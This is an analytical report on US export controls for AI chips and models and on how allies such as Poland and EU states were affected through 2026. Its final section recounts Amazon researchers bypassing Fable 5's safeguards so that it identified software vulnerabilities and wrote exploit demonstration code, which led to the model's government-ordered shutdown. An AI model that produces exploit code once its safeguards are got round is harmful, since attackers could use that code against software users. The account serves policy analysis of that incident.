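Buyers in eighteen partners could import as many chips as they liked, provided that their ultimate parent company was also from one of them or the United States. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies elsewhere without American permission. For countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, the bureau would continue to presume that applications should be refused.

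All other countries fell into a middle group, which included Switzerland, India and Yemen. The bureau would normally approve licences for each of these countries until its imports reached a national cap, and refuse them after that. The cap was the same for every country in the group, regardless of population or economic size.

Even the 18 partners received only an exception to a licence requirement, which is weaker than a guarantee of access. Washington did not commit to keeping any of them on the list.

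### What Poland could have bought

The rule set its limits in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts these limits into Nvidia H100s, then the standard chip for AI work. Each H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the cap of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027 comes to 49,901 chips.

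In Poland, for example, a university that wanted 1,000 H100s would not have needed a licence, because a small-order exception let each buyer import up to 1,699 a year, and these chips did not count towards the national cap. A Polish cloud company ordering 20,000 would have needed a licence and would probably have received one, but its order would have used up two-fifths of the country's three-year allowance. If a second company had then ordered 30,000, Poland would have exceeded its cap by 99 chips, and any later applicant would have faced refusal until the end of 2027.

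Poland could have raised its cap to as much as twice the original level by giving the US government formal assurances. A Polish company could also have applied to become an approved data-centre operator, which would have given it a separate and much larger allowance that grew every few months.

| Route open to Polish buyers | Limit in units | In H100s | In newer GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,699 | About 450 |
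| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,901 | About 13,200 |
| National cap if doubled | 1.58 billion | About 99,800 | About 26,400 |
| One approved Polish operator, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 319,900 | About 84,400 |

The right-hand column shows why the caps were tighter than they looked. The rule limited total processing power, so a country that bought newer chips could buy fewer of them. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion and noted that they provided more computing power than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. But developers were already building much larger clusters, and the cap did not rise. CSIS estimated that by 2027 it would allow only about 6,400 of that year's chips.

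The approved-operator route offered generous access to chips but imposed strict conditions. An operator had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, report its chip inventory twice a year, give Washington a list of its customers and accept inspections. The security standards even covered guard patrols and banned windows in server rooms. The customer lists would have extended Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect to data centres owned by others. Approval also depended on an arrangement between the two governments, and the operator could lose its status if either government cancelled that arrangement.

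Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partner countries could apply for a broader approval that covered data centres in many countries. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's national cap. Polish users still had plenty of ways to rent computing power, but the rule made it much easier for a foreign company than for a Polish one to own the machines.

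### The control on closed models

The Diffusion Rule also restricted model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the control would initially cover closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. CSIS put the training compute of leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, at around a tenth of that.

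Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could store these weights in most countries if their facilities met the security standards. A French developer, for example, could have run such a model in its own data centre in Warsaw. But it would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Polish company, and the bureau would normally have refused. This applied even if the developer had trained the model in France, because another foreign direct product rule covered weights produced on chips subject to American law.

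An approved Polish operator also needed permission to train a closed model above the threshold in Poland, no matter how many chips it owned. It could adapt an existing model without permission, using up to a quarter of the computing operations used to train the original.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. CSIS saw an unintended incentive for countries in the middle group to escape the control by developing and using open models, to which Chinese companies were the most prolific contributors.

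The Diffusion Rule did not restrict access to hosted models. A Polish hospital could have kept sending questions to an American model, and the rule's conditions for approved data-centre operators expressly allowed them to offer such a service. The rule also exempted the regular foreign employees of companies based in the United States and the 18 partner countries. The June 2026 directive restricted hosted access and did not exempt such employees.

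### The allies left off the list

The list of 18 partners cut through both the EU and NATO:

- Fourteen countries that belong to both were missing: Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.
- Three more EU members were missing: Austria, Cyprus and Malta.
- Five more NATO members were missing: Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey.

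Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but a Dutch company that had imported chips under the exception would have needed American permission to send them to a customer in Poland. On the day of the announcement, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement of concern. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Poland's government also criticised the decision. India and Israel were among the partners outside Europe that complained, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

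The bureau published its list without explaining its decision on each country. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose export enforcement matched its own, and doubted that some otherwise dependable allies met this standard. The Carnegie Endowment, however, considers that the excluded European countries presented little risk of smuggling, and recommended adding the entire EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group. It also criticised the rule because it described no way for other countries to join that group. Poland, for example, could negotiate for more chips, but the rule did not explain how it could gain the same status as Germany.

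These governments were asking for more American chips. The caps never took effect, so none of them had to find a substitute. Their protests are therefore evidence that they took offence and wanted the technology, but do not yet amount to hedging.

### The case for the rule and the warning against it

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the framework would keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that, as models improved, they could help people without specialist training develop chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks.

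A worldwide limit had a practical advantage over restricting countries one at a time, because smugglers moved whenever Washington closed a route and inspectors could not follow every chip. If most countries imported only what they could plausibly use, there would be fewer spare chips to divert. Washington could also offer a government more chips in exchange for better enforcement or an agreement to keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres.

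Defenders could add that few countries would notice the caps. By the estimates CSIS used, more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the partner countries, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 chips. CSIS replied that the caps would hurt several countries badly, above all Malaysia, which was on course to have the third-largest data-centre capacity in the world. It also argued that telling a country it was unlikely to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

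CSIS's larger warning was that countries in the middle group might, over time, work together on less advanced chips, data centres and models that were good enough to give them some independence. They would be "de-risking" from the United States, as Western governments had recommended doing with China. CSIS expected this to happen slowly, with no open break. The usual expectation was that these countries would either earn promotion to the top group or turn to China.

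The weight this warning deserves depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive. CSIS conceded that if human-level AI were two or three years away, Washington might reasonably accept some resentment to keep control of it. If the competition lasted decades, the lost goodwill would outweigh what the caps gained. The rule did not last long enough to test this prediction. The complaint about Poland is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast. Limiting a close ally with a low smuggling risk gained Washington little security and offended that ally at once.

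The rule's small-order exception was also a weak point. The Carnegie Endowment argued that a buyer could set up several shell organisations and buy 1,700 chips through each, and it proposed a starting limit of about 300. A smuggler might therefore have obtained chips more easily than a Polish cloud company that followed the Diffusion Rule.

### Withdrawn in May 2025, in force until November 2026

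On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the rule for burdening American companies and for damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The excluded allies had made the same objection. But Nvidia had also opposed the rule, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported, and the new administration was keen to sell American AI abroad. The allies' protests probably helped, but a powerful industry wanted the same result.

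According to Nextgov, that day's announcement also included new guidance that using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. An ally that had considered Huawei as a fallback supplier now faced a legal risk from the United States if it bought those chips.

The department promised to replace the rule and formally repeal it, but for a long time did neither. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because the department had only announced the start of a repeal and GAO knew of no further steps. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

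A company that shipped 60,000 H100s to Poland in the meantime was relying on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to pursue violations of export law, so companies still had to assess their legal risk. The Commerce Department had still not repealed the rule when it issued the June directive.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new regulation removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The addition of Brazil fits the Carnegie Endowment's May 2025 prediction that, without a general system, smuggling routes would keep shifting and Washington would keep adding countries,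 perhaps in Latin America.

Buyers with American parent companies are exempt from the new licence requirement in those five countries, subject to reporting. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in São Paulo can import without one. American-owned companies still have this advantage even though the national caps have been removed.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the main purpose of the November regulation was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. The regulation also applies in allied countries, so anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in Germany now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance,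 or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already sold this much to Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

The part of the Diffusion Rule that extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips survived, and it matters to every ally. The 2022 foreign direct product rule had covered such chips when they were bound for China. The 2025 version covered them whatever their destination, and the November regulation kept that worldwide reach. Most allies do not currently need a licence for these chips. But a Taiwanese-made chip on its way to Warsaw is already subject to American export law, and Washington can require a licence for it by adding Poland to a list, as it did with Brazil.

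## 2025 to March 2026: Washington promotes its AI abroad while allies doubt its reliability

In July 2025, two months after dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration set out to sell American AI to every country willing to align with the United States. By then Washington had briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and a prosecutor in The Hague had lost a Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Over the following months, allies bought more American technology but also grew more worried about depending on it.

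### From rationing to promotion

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for exporting American chips, models, software, applications and standards to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". The Biden administration had worried most about chips leaking to China. The new plan gave more weight to the risk that countries unable to buy enough American AI would come to depend on a rival's. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, had anticipated this change from the Trump administration's earlier AI deals with Gulf states, and thought promoting American AI would require sustained diplomacy to succeed.

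Along with the offer, the plan called on allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling a rival what American companies may not. If allies did backfill, it recommended using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with another. It also proposed new controls on the parts inside chipmaking machines. This mattered most to Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf make components for ASML. Under President Biden, Washington had already pressed European governments to restrict such parts, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

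Calcara and Meyers think the plan was meant to make buyers more dependent on the United States. If so, an ally that accepted the offer would get better technology but find it harder to refuse the controls.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 to carry out the plan's export aims. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sets the goal of worldwide adoption of American AI, including American standards and "governance models". The Commerce Department runs the export programme and published its rules in the Federal Register (2026) the following April.

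Companies apply as a group, called a consortium, and do not need to have found a buyer. They must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
5. applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or government administration

An American company must lead the group, and a foreign company's American subsidiary does not qualify. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot take part even as subcontractors. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Many packages could fall below that share because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, but the department can still approve them.

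The model's owner must normally be at least 51 percent American-owned, but two exceptions matter to allies. First, an American company may build a package around a foreign open-weight model if the company deploys and supports the model itself. A French model would qualify, but a Chinese one would not. Second, the department can name a foreign company a "National Champion Enterprise". That company may then supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in its home country. A French company selling a closed model could join a package for France but not one for Belgium.

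These exceptions partly answered a complaint in the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The paper, written when foreign companies appeared to be ineligible, warned that excluding them made the programme less attractive to foreign partners.

The department checks each application for completeness and then aims to decide within 60 days whether the package serves the national interest. Approved packages go on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. Officials may also introduce the sellers to ministries, refer them to federal lenders and give priority to their export licence applications. Approval does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

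All of this help goes to the seller. The rules do not guarantee buyers continued service, and every sale remains subject to export controls. The Commerce Department was still accepting applications when it issued the June directive on 12 June 2026.

The department received 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). It approved the first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a second phase, due to open on 30 November, would let companies seek help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

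It is too early to tell how much the programme will add to American sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as a foreign policy tool instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, a business software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might have pursued such deals without the programme.

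### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration on 12 December. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Canada, Taiwan, the EU and the OECD as guests. The Hudson Institute (2026) notes that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by late January. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports 25 signatories by August.

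*Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) described the founders as the partners Washington trusted most in AI. If so, Washington's preferences had changed since January, when the Diffusion Rule put Israel and Singapore, both founders of Pax Silica, in the middle group. Canada, France and Germany, which the rule had favoured, were not founders.

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. In the text, attached to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" approaches to supply-chain security and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. The declaration sets no quantities, deadlines or penalties and does not mention China.

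The signatories come closest to guaranteeing access when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. But the declaration does not define a trusted partner or say that signing makes a country one. It also does not require a government to warn or consult the others before cutting them off. In Snyder's terms, that ambiguity strengthens Washington's bargaining position.

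The Atlantic Council reports that signatories would get a "concierge" service for buying American AI products. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the offer of access a "volte-face" from the Diffusion Rule and noted in March 2026 that Washington had not yet attached licensing requirements to it. Singapore was among the founders, but eight months later the licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still applied to it.

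Sweden and Greece were the only EU members that had signed by the time Calcara and Meyers wrote in April 2026. They could not tell whether Washington had deliberately left out the EU or most of its members had chosen to stay away. Washington wanted the Netherlands to join because of ASML, but the Dutch hesitated to enter an American-led group that sidelined the EU. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* links the membership to an American strategy based on the view that a divided Europe is easier to manage. The EU attended the launch as a guest, which makes deliberate exclusion less likely, although dealing with national governments separately would still have suited Washington.

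### Selling the H200 to China

Four days before the Pax Silica signing, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee on the sales. Calcara and Meyers write that the H200 has about six times the processing performance of the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China.

The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. In January 2025, the Biden administration planned to limit how many of these chips Poland could buy. By December, the Trump administration was willing to sell the H200 to China, the country the controls were meant to hold back.

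It was also the latest of several changes of direction within a year, which Calcara and Meyers describe:

| 2025 | American decision or statement |
|---|---|
| April | Banned sales of the H20 to China |
| July | Allowed them again, reportedly for a 15 percent fee |
| September | Proposed extending controls to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms |
| October | Suspended that extension after President Trump met President Xi |
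| November | President Trump said Nvidia's best chips would be reserved for American companies |
| December | President Trump said China could buy the H200 |

Some of these changes also affected allies. China answered the September proposal by restricting exports to all countries of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. European companies faced shortages because of an American rule that their governments had no part in making, a mild case of what Snyder calls entrapment. China suspended its restrictions for a year as part of the October truce.

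The November remark was potentially more serious because it grouped allies with China. Washington did not turn it into a rule, and Nvidia kept selling its best chips to allied countries.

Supporters of looser controls argued that selling the H200 would keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia, whereas strict controls cost American companies revenue and gave China a reason to build its own chips. But Beijing was already telling its large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, so it was doubtful that China would let itself become reliant.

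Calcara and Meyers report that European leaders feared any part of American policy could change in a deal with China. They also found it unclear whether the controls now served security, industrial policy or revenue. The H200 decision made it harder for Dutch and Japanese ministers to justify their own companies' lost sales in China.

### Intelligence, email, fighter jets and Greenland

On 5 March 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky had argued on camera at the White House a few days earlier. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system that supplied commercial satellite images. Washington lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

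Accounts differ on how complete the pause was and how much it helped Russia's offensive in the Kursk region. Washington broke no alliance obligation, because Ukraine had no defence treaty with the United States. But the suspension of the image accounts was an early example of the risk with hosted AI models. Ukraine depended in wartime on a service run by a private company, and the US government could withdraw it at once to put pressure on Kyiv.

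The second incident involved the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whose members include most American allies. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

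Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected from its services, but said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to the court itself. It is still unclear whether the company or the court disconnected him. American sanctions had led to an official in the Netherlands losing access to his email without any Dutch decision. Later that year the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative, although office software is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

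The F-35 rumour has the weakest factual basis. After the pause in aid to Ukraine, some European politicians and commentators suggested that Washington could disable allies' fighter jets with a remote "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 office and the Belgian and Swiss defence authorities all denied that one existed, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

But the United States could eventually ground the jets without a switch. Foreign operators depend on it for spare parts, software updates and much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. If that support stopped, the jets would still fly at first but would become less useful and harder to maintain over weeks and months. Such a cutoff would resemble a ban on new AI chips more than the withdrawal of a hosted model.

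Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more F-35s, despite doubts about the aircraft. On 17 January 2026 President Trump threatened Denmark, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden with tariffs that would last until they accepted an American purchase of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. On 21 January he ruled out taking Greenland by force, which he had previously declined to do. He then announced the framework of a deal with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and dropped the tariffs.

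The threat and its withdrawal are on the public record. The framework's contents were disputed from the start, and Denmark insisted it would not negotiate over sovereignty. No one can know how far President Trump would have gone.

The Greenland crisis worried allies because it showed that a dispute unrelated to technology could quickly put their economic relations with Washington at risk, although the United States did not cut off any technology. All eight threatened countries had been favoured partners under the Diffusion Rule, and Britain had signed the Pax Silica declaration five weeks before the threat. Sweden still signed the declaration within three months of the threat, which suggests that its government valued access to American technology or at least wanted to take part in the discussions.

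### NATO buys Maven

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the intelligence pause ended, NATO signed a contract for the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system combines information from satellites, sensors and reports on one screen, and helps commanders identify targets and plan operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. NATO bought the system for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium that directs the alliance's military operations.

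NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from when it set out its requirements. It did not publish the price. European commanders had watched Ukraine use such software against Russia and wanted the same advantage soon. A European system of similar scope would have taken longer to build and test.

Maven increases NATO's reliance on an American supplier, but the United States would damage its own operations by withdrawing it from Allied Command Operations. An American general leads the command, and American forces in Europe work with the allies that use the system. An allied government that buys similar software for its own forces does not have the same protection against a cutoff.

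European governments were also making larger commitments to American AI. Calcara and Meyers write that Europe had agreed to buy large volumes of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States to avoid higher tariffs. These commitments are weak evidence that Europeans trusted Washington, because Europe made them partly under pressure.

### Why a broad transatlantic agreement looked unfeasible

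Calcara and Meyers concluded in April 2026 that a "grand strategic agreement" on AI between the EU and the United States appeared unfeasible. They blamed unpredictable American policy, disagreement over China, and Washington's habit of treating allies as "export destinations" rather than partners with their own interests.

The record of 2025 strongly supports the point about unpredictability. An agreement on chip controls is of little use to a European government if the United States might relax the same controls in a deal with China. Europe is also partly responsible for the disagreement over China. Washington openly treats China as a threat, but EU members take different positions, and some object to the European Commission having any role in export controls. These divisions would have made it hard for even a dependable American administration to negotiate with Europe as a whole.

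Calcara and Meyers criticize how both the Biden and second Trump administrations have treated allies, though they consider the latter worse. The Biden administration also gave allies little say in the Diffusion Rule and in the subsidies it used to draw foreign factories to the United States.

Europe had some bargaining power through ASML and through IMEC, a Belgian chip laboratory whose research benefits American companies. But it had only about 4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its governments found it hard to use their strengths together. To become more productive, European companies also needed American AI, even as politicians talked of reducing dependence on it.

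Washington and the EU had cooperated well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when they agreed on a common list of goods to keep from Russian arms makers. They shared a view of that threat but had no such agreement on China. Calcara and Meyers therefore recommended starting with regular talks, joint planning for AI security risks, and action against a flood of cheap Chinese legacy chips, the older types used in products such as cars, because both sides have manufacturers to protect. Calcara and Meyers hoped that success would persuade Washington to treat the EU as a partner, and that a club of democracies including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might follow in the long run.

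The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration that June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), but the declaration contains no obligations and is far from the agreement that Calcara and Meyers had in mind.

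## April to June 2026: Mythos, Fable and the 18-day shutdown

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Two months later it publicly released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. On the fourth day, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

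### Who was inside Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Defenders with the model could repair such flaws before attackers found them, so it mattered who received it first.

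Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were all American: the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them. Allies benefited indirectly, since fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects users everywhere. But these partners had little reason to check software used in only one allied country, such as a records system for Danish hospitals.

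European cyber agencies were almost entirely outside the programme. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight of them in April, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had not been able to test the model.

EU officials pressed for access in May. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. European law gave the Commission some leverage over Anthropic but none over an American export control.

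Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May, and Anthropic then offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) describes the offer as the first extension of access beyond the United States and Britain. An ENISA spokesperson told Dubois and Murgia, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed."

The US government already influenced which foreigners could use Mythos. In April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas,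 which the administration approved.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors, but does not name the organisations or countries.

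The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to its list after the government approved it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that American officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. If those reports are right, a large company in an allied country lost access to Mythos at Washington's request before the June directive, without any public order. The dispute damaged trust between Anthropic and American security officials, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

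### From a phone call to a shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the US government knew the release date and did not object.

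Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

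| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass | Sources familiar with Amazon |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies also call senior officials | Axios |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | An administration official |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" | A source at Anthropic |
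| 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios, Herrera and Nolan |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's account, describes about 24 hours of efforts to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's side says the government had not previously told the company of any national security threat and gave no details during the 1 pm call. Anthropic kept the models online past the 90-minute deadline given in that call. Lutnick's letter imposing the export control arrived nearly three hours after the deadline and took effect immediately.

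Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central requirement, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He made no exception for allies, including Britain, whose institute had helped test Fable.

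### Why Americans lost the models too

Anthropic already blocked users in China and could have tried to block users in other countries the same way. But the directive depended on nationality as well as location, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could not distinguish a French student in Boston from her American classmate.

Many requests also come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, explains that an internal tool or automated agent could create a deemed export by passing on a foreign employee's request. Suppose a Canadian on a temporary visa types a question into a Chicago bank's program, which forwards it to Fable. Anthropic sees only the bank's account, but it may have supplied a controlled model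 to a foreigner.

The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could keep researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no way to sort its users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick may have intended that result. In a post reproduced on Backlist, a Wall Street Journal reporter wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use "means we can't have the model out". Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point." If this second-hand account of a private conversation is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take the model off the market, and allies lost access because export controls were the tool he had available. The law professor Théodore Christakis likewise argues in *The Anthropic episode*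 (2026) that the directive was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Officials did not apply the same control to competitors because they believed no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

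Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and Anthropic had called those abilities too dangerous for general release. If a tester could get past one safeguard within two days, officials had reason to fear that an attacker might get past the rest, regardless of the particular flaws Amazon found. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

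Semafor also reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. A Chinese intelligence service would therefore have gained nothing from this bypass that it could not get from a Chinese model.

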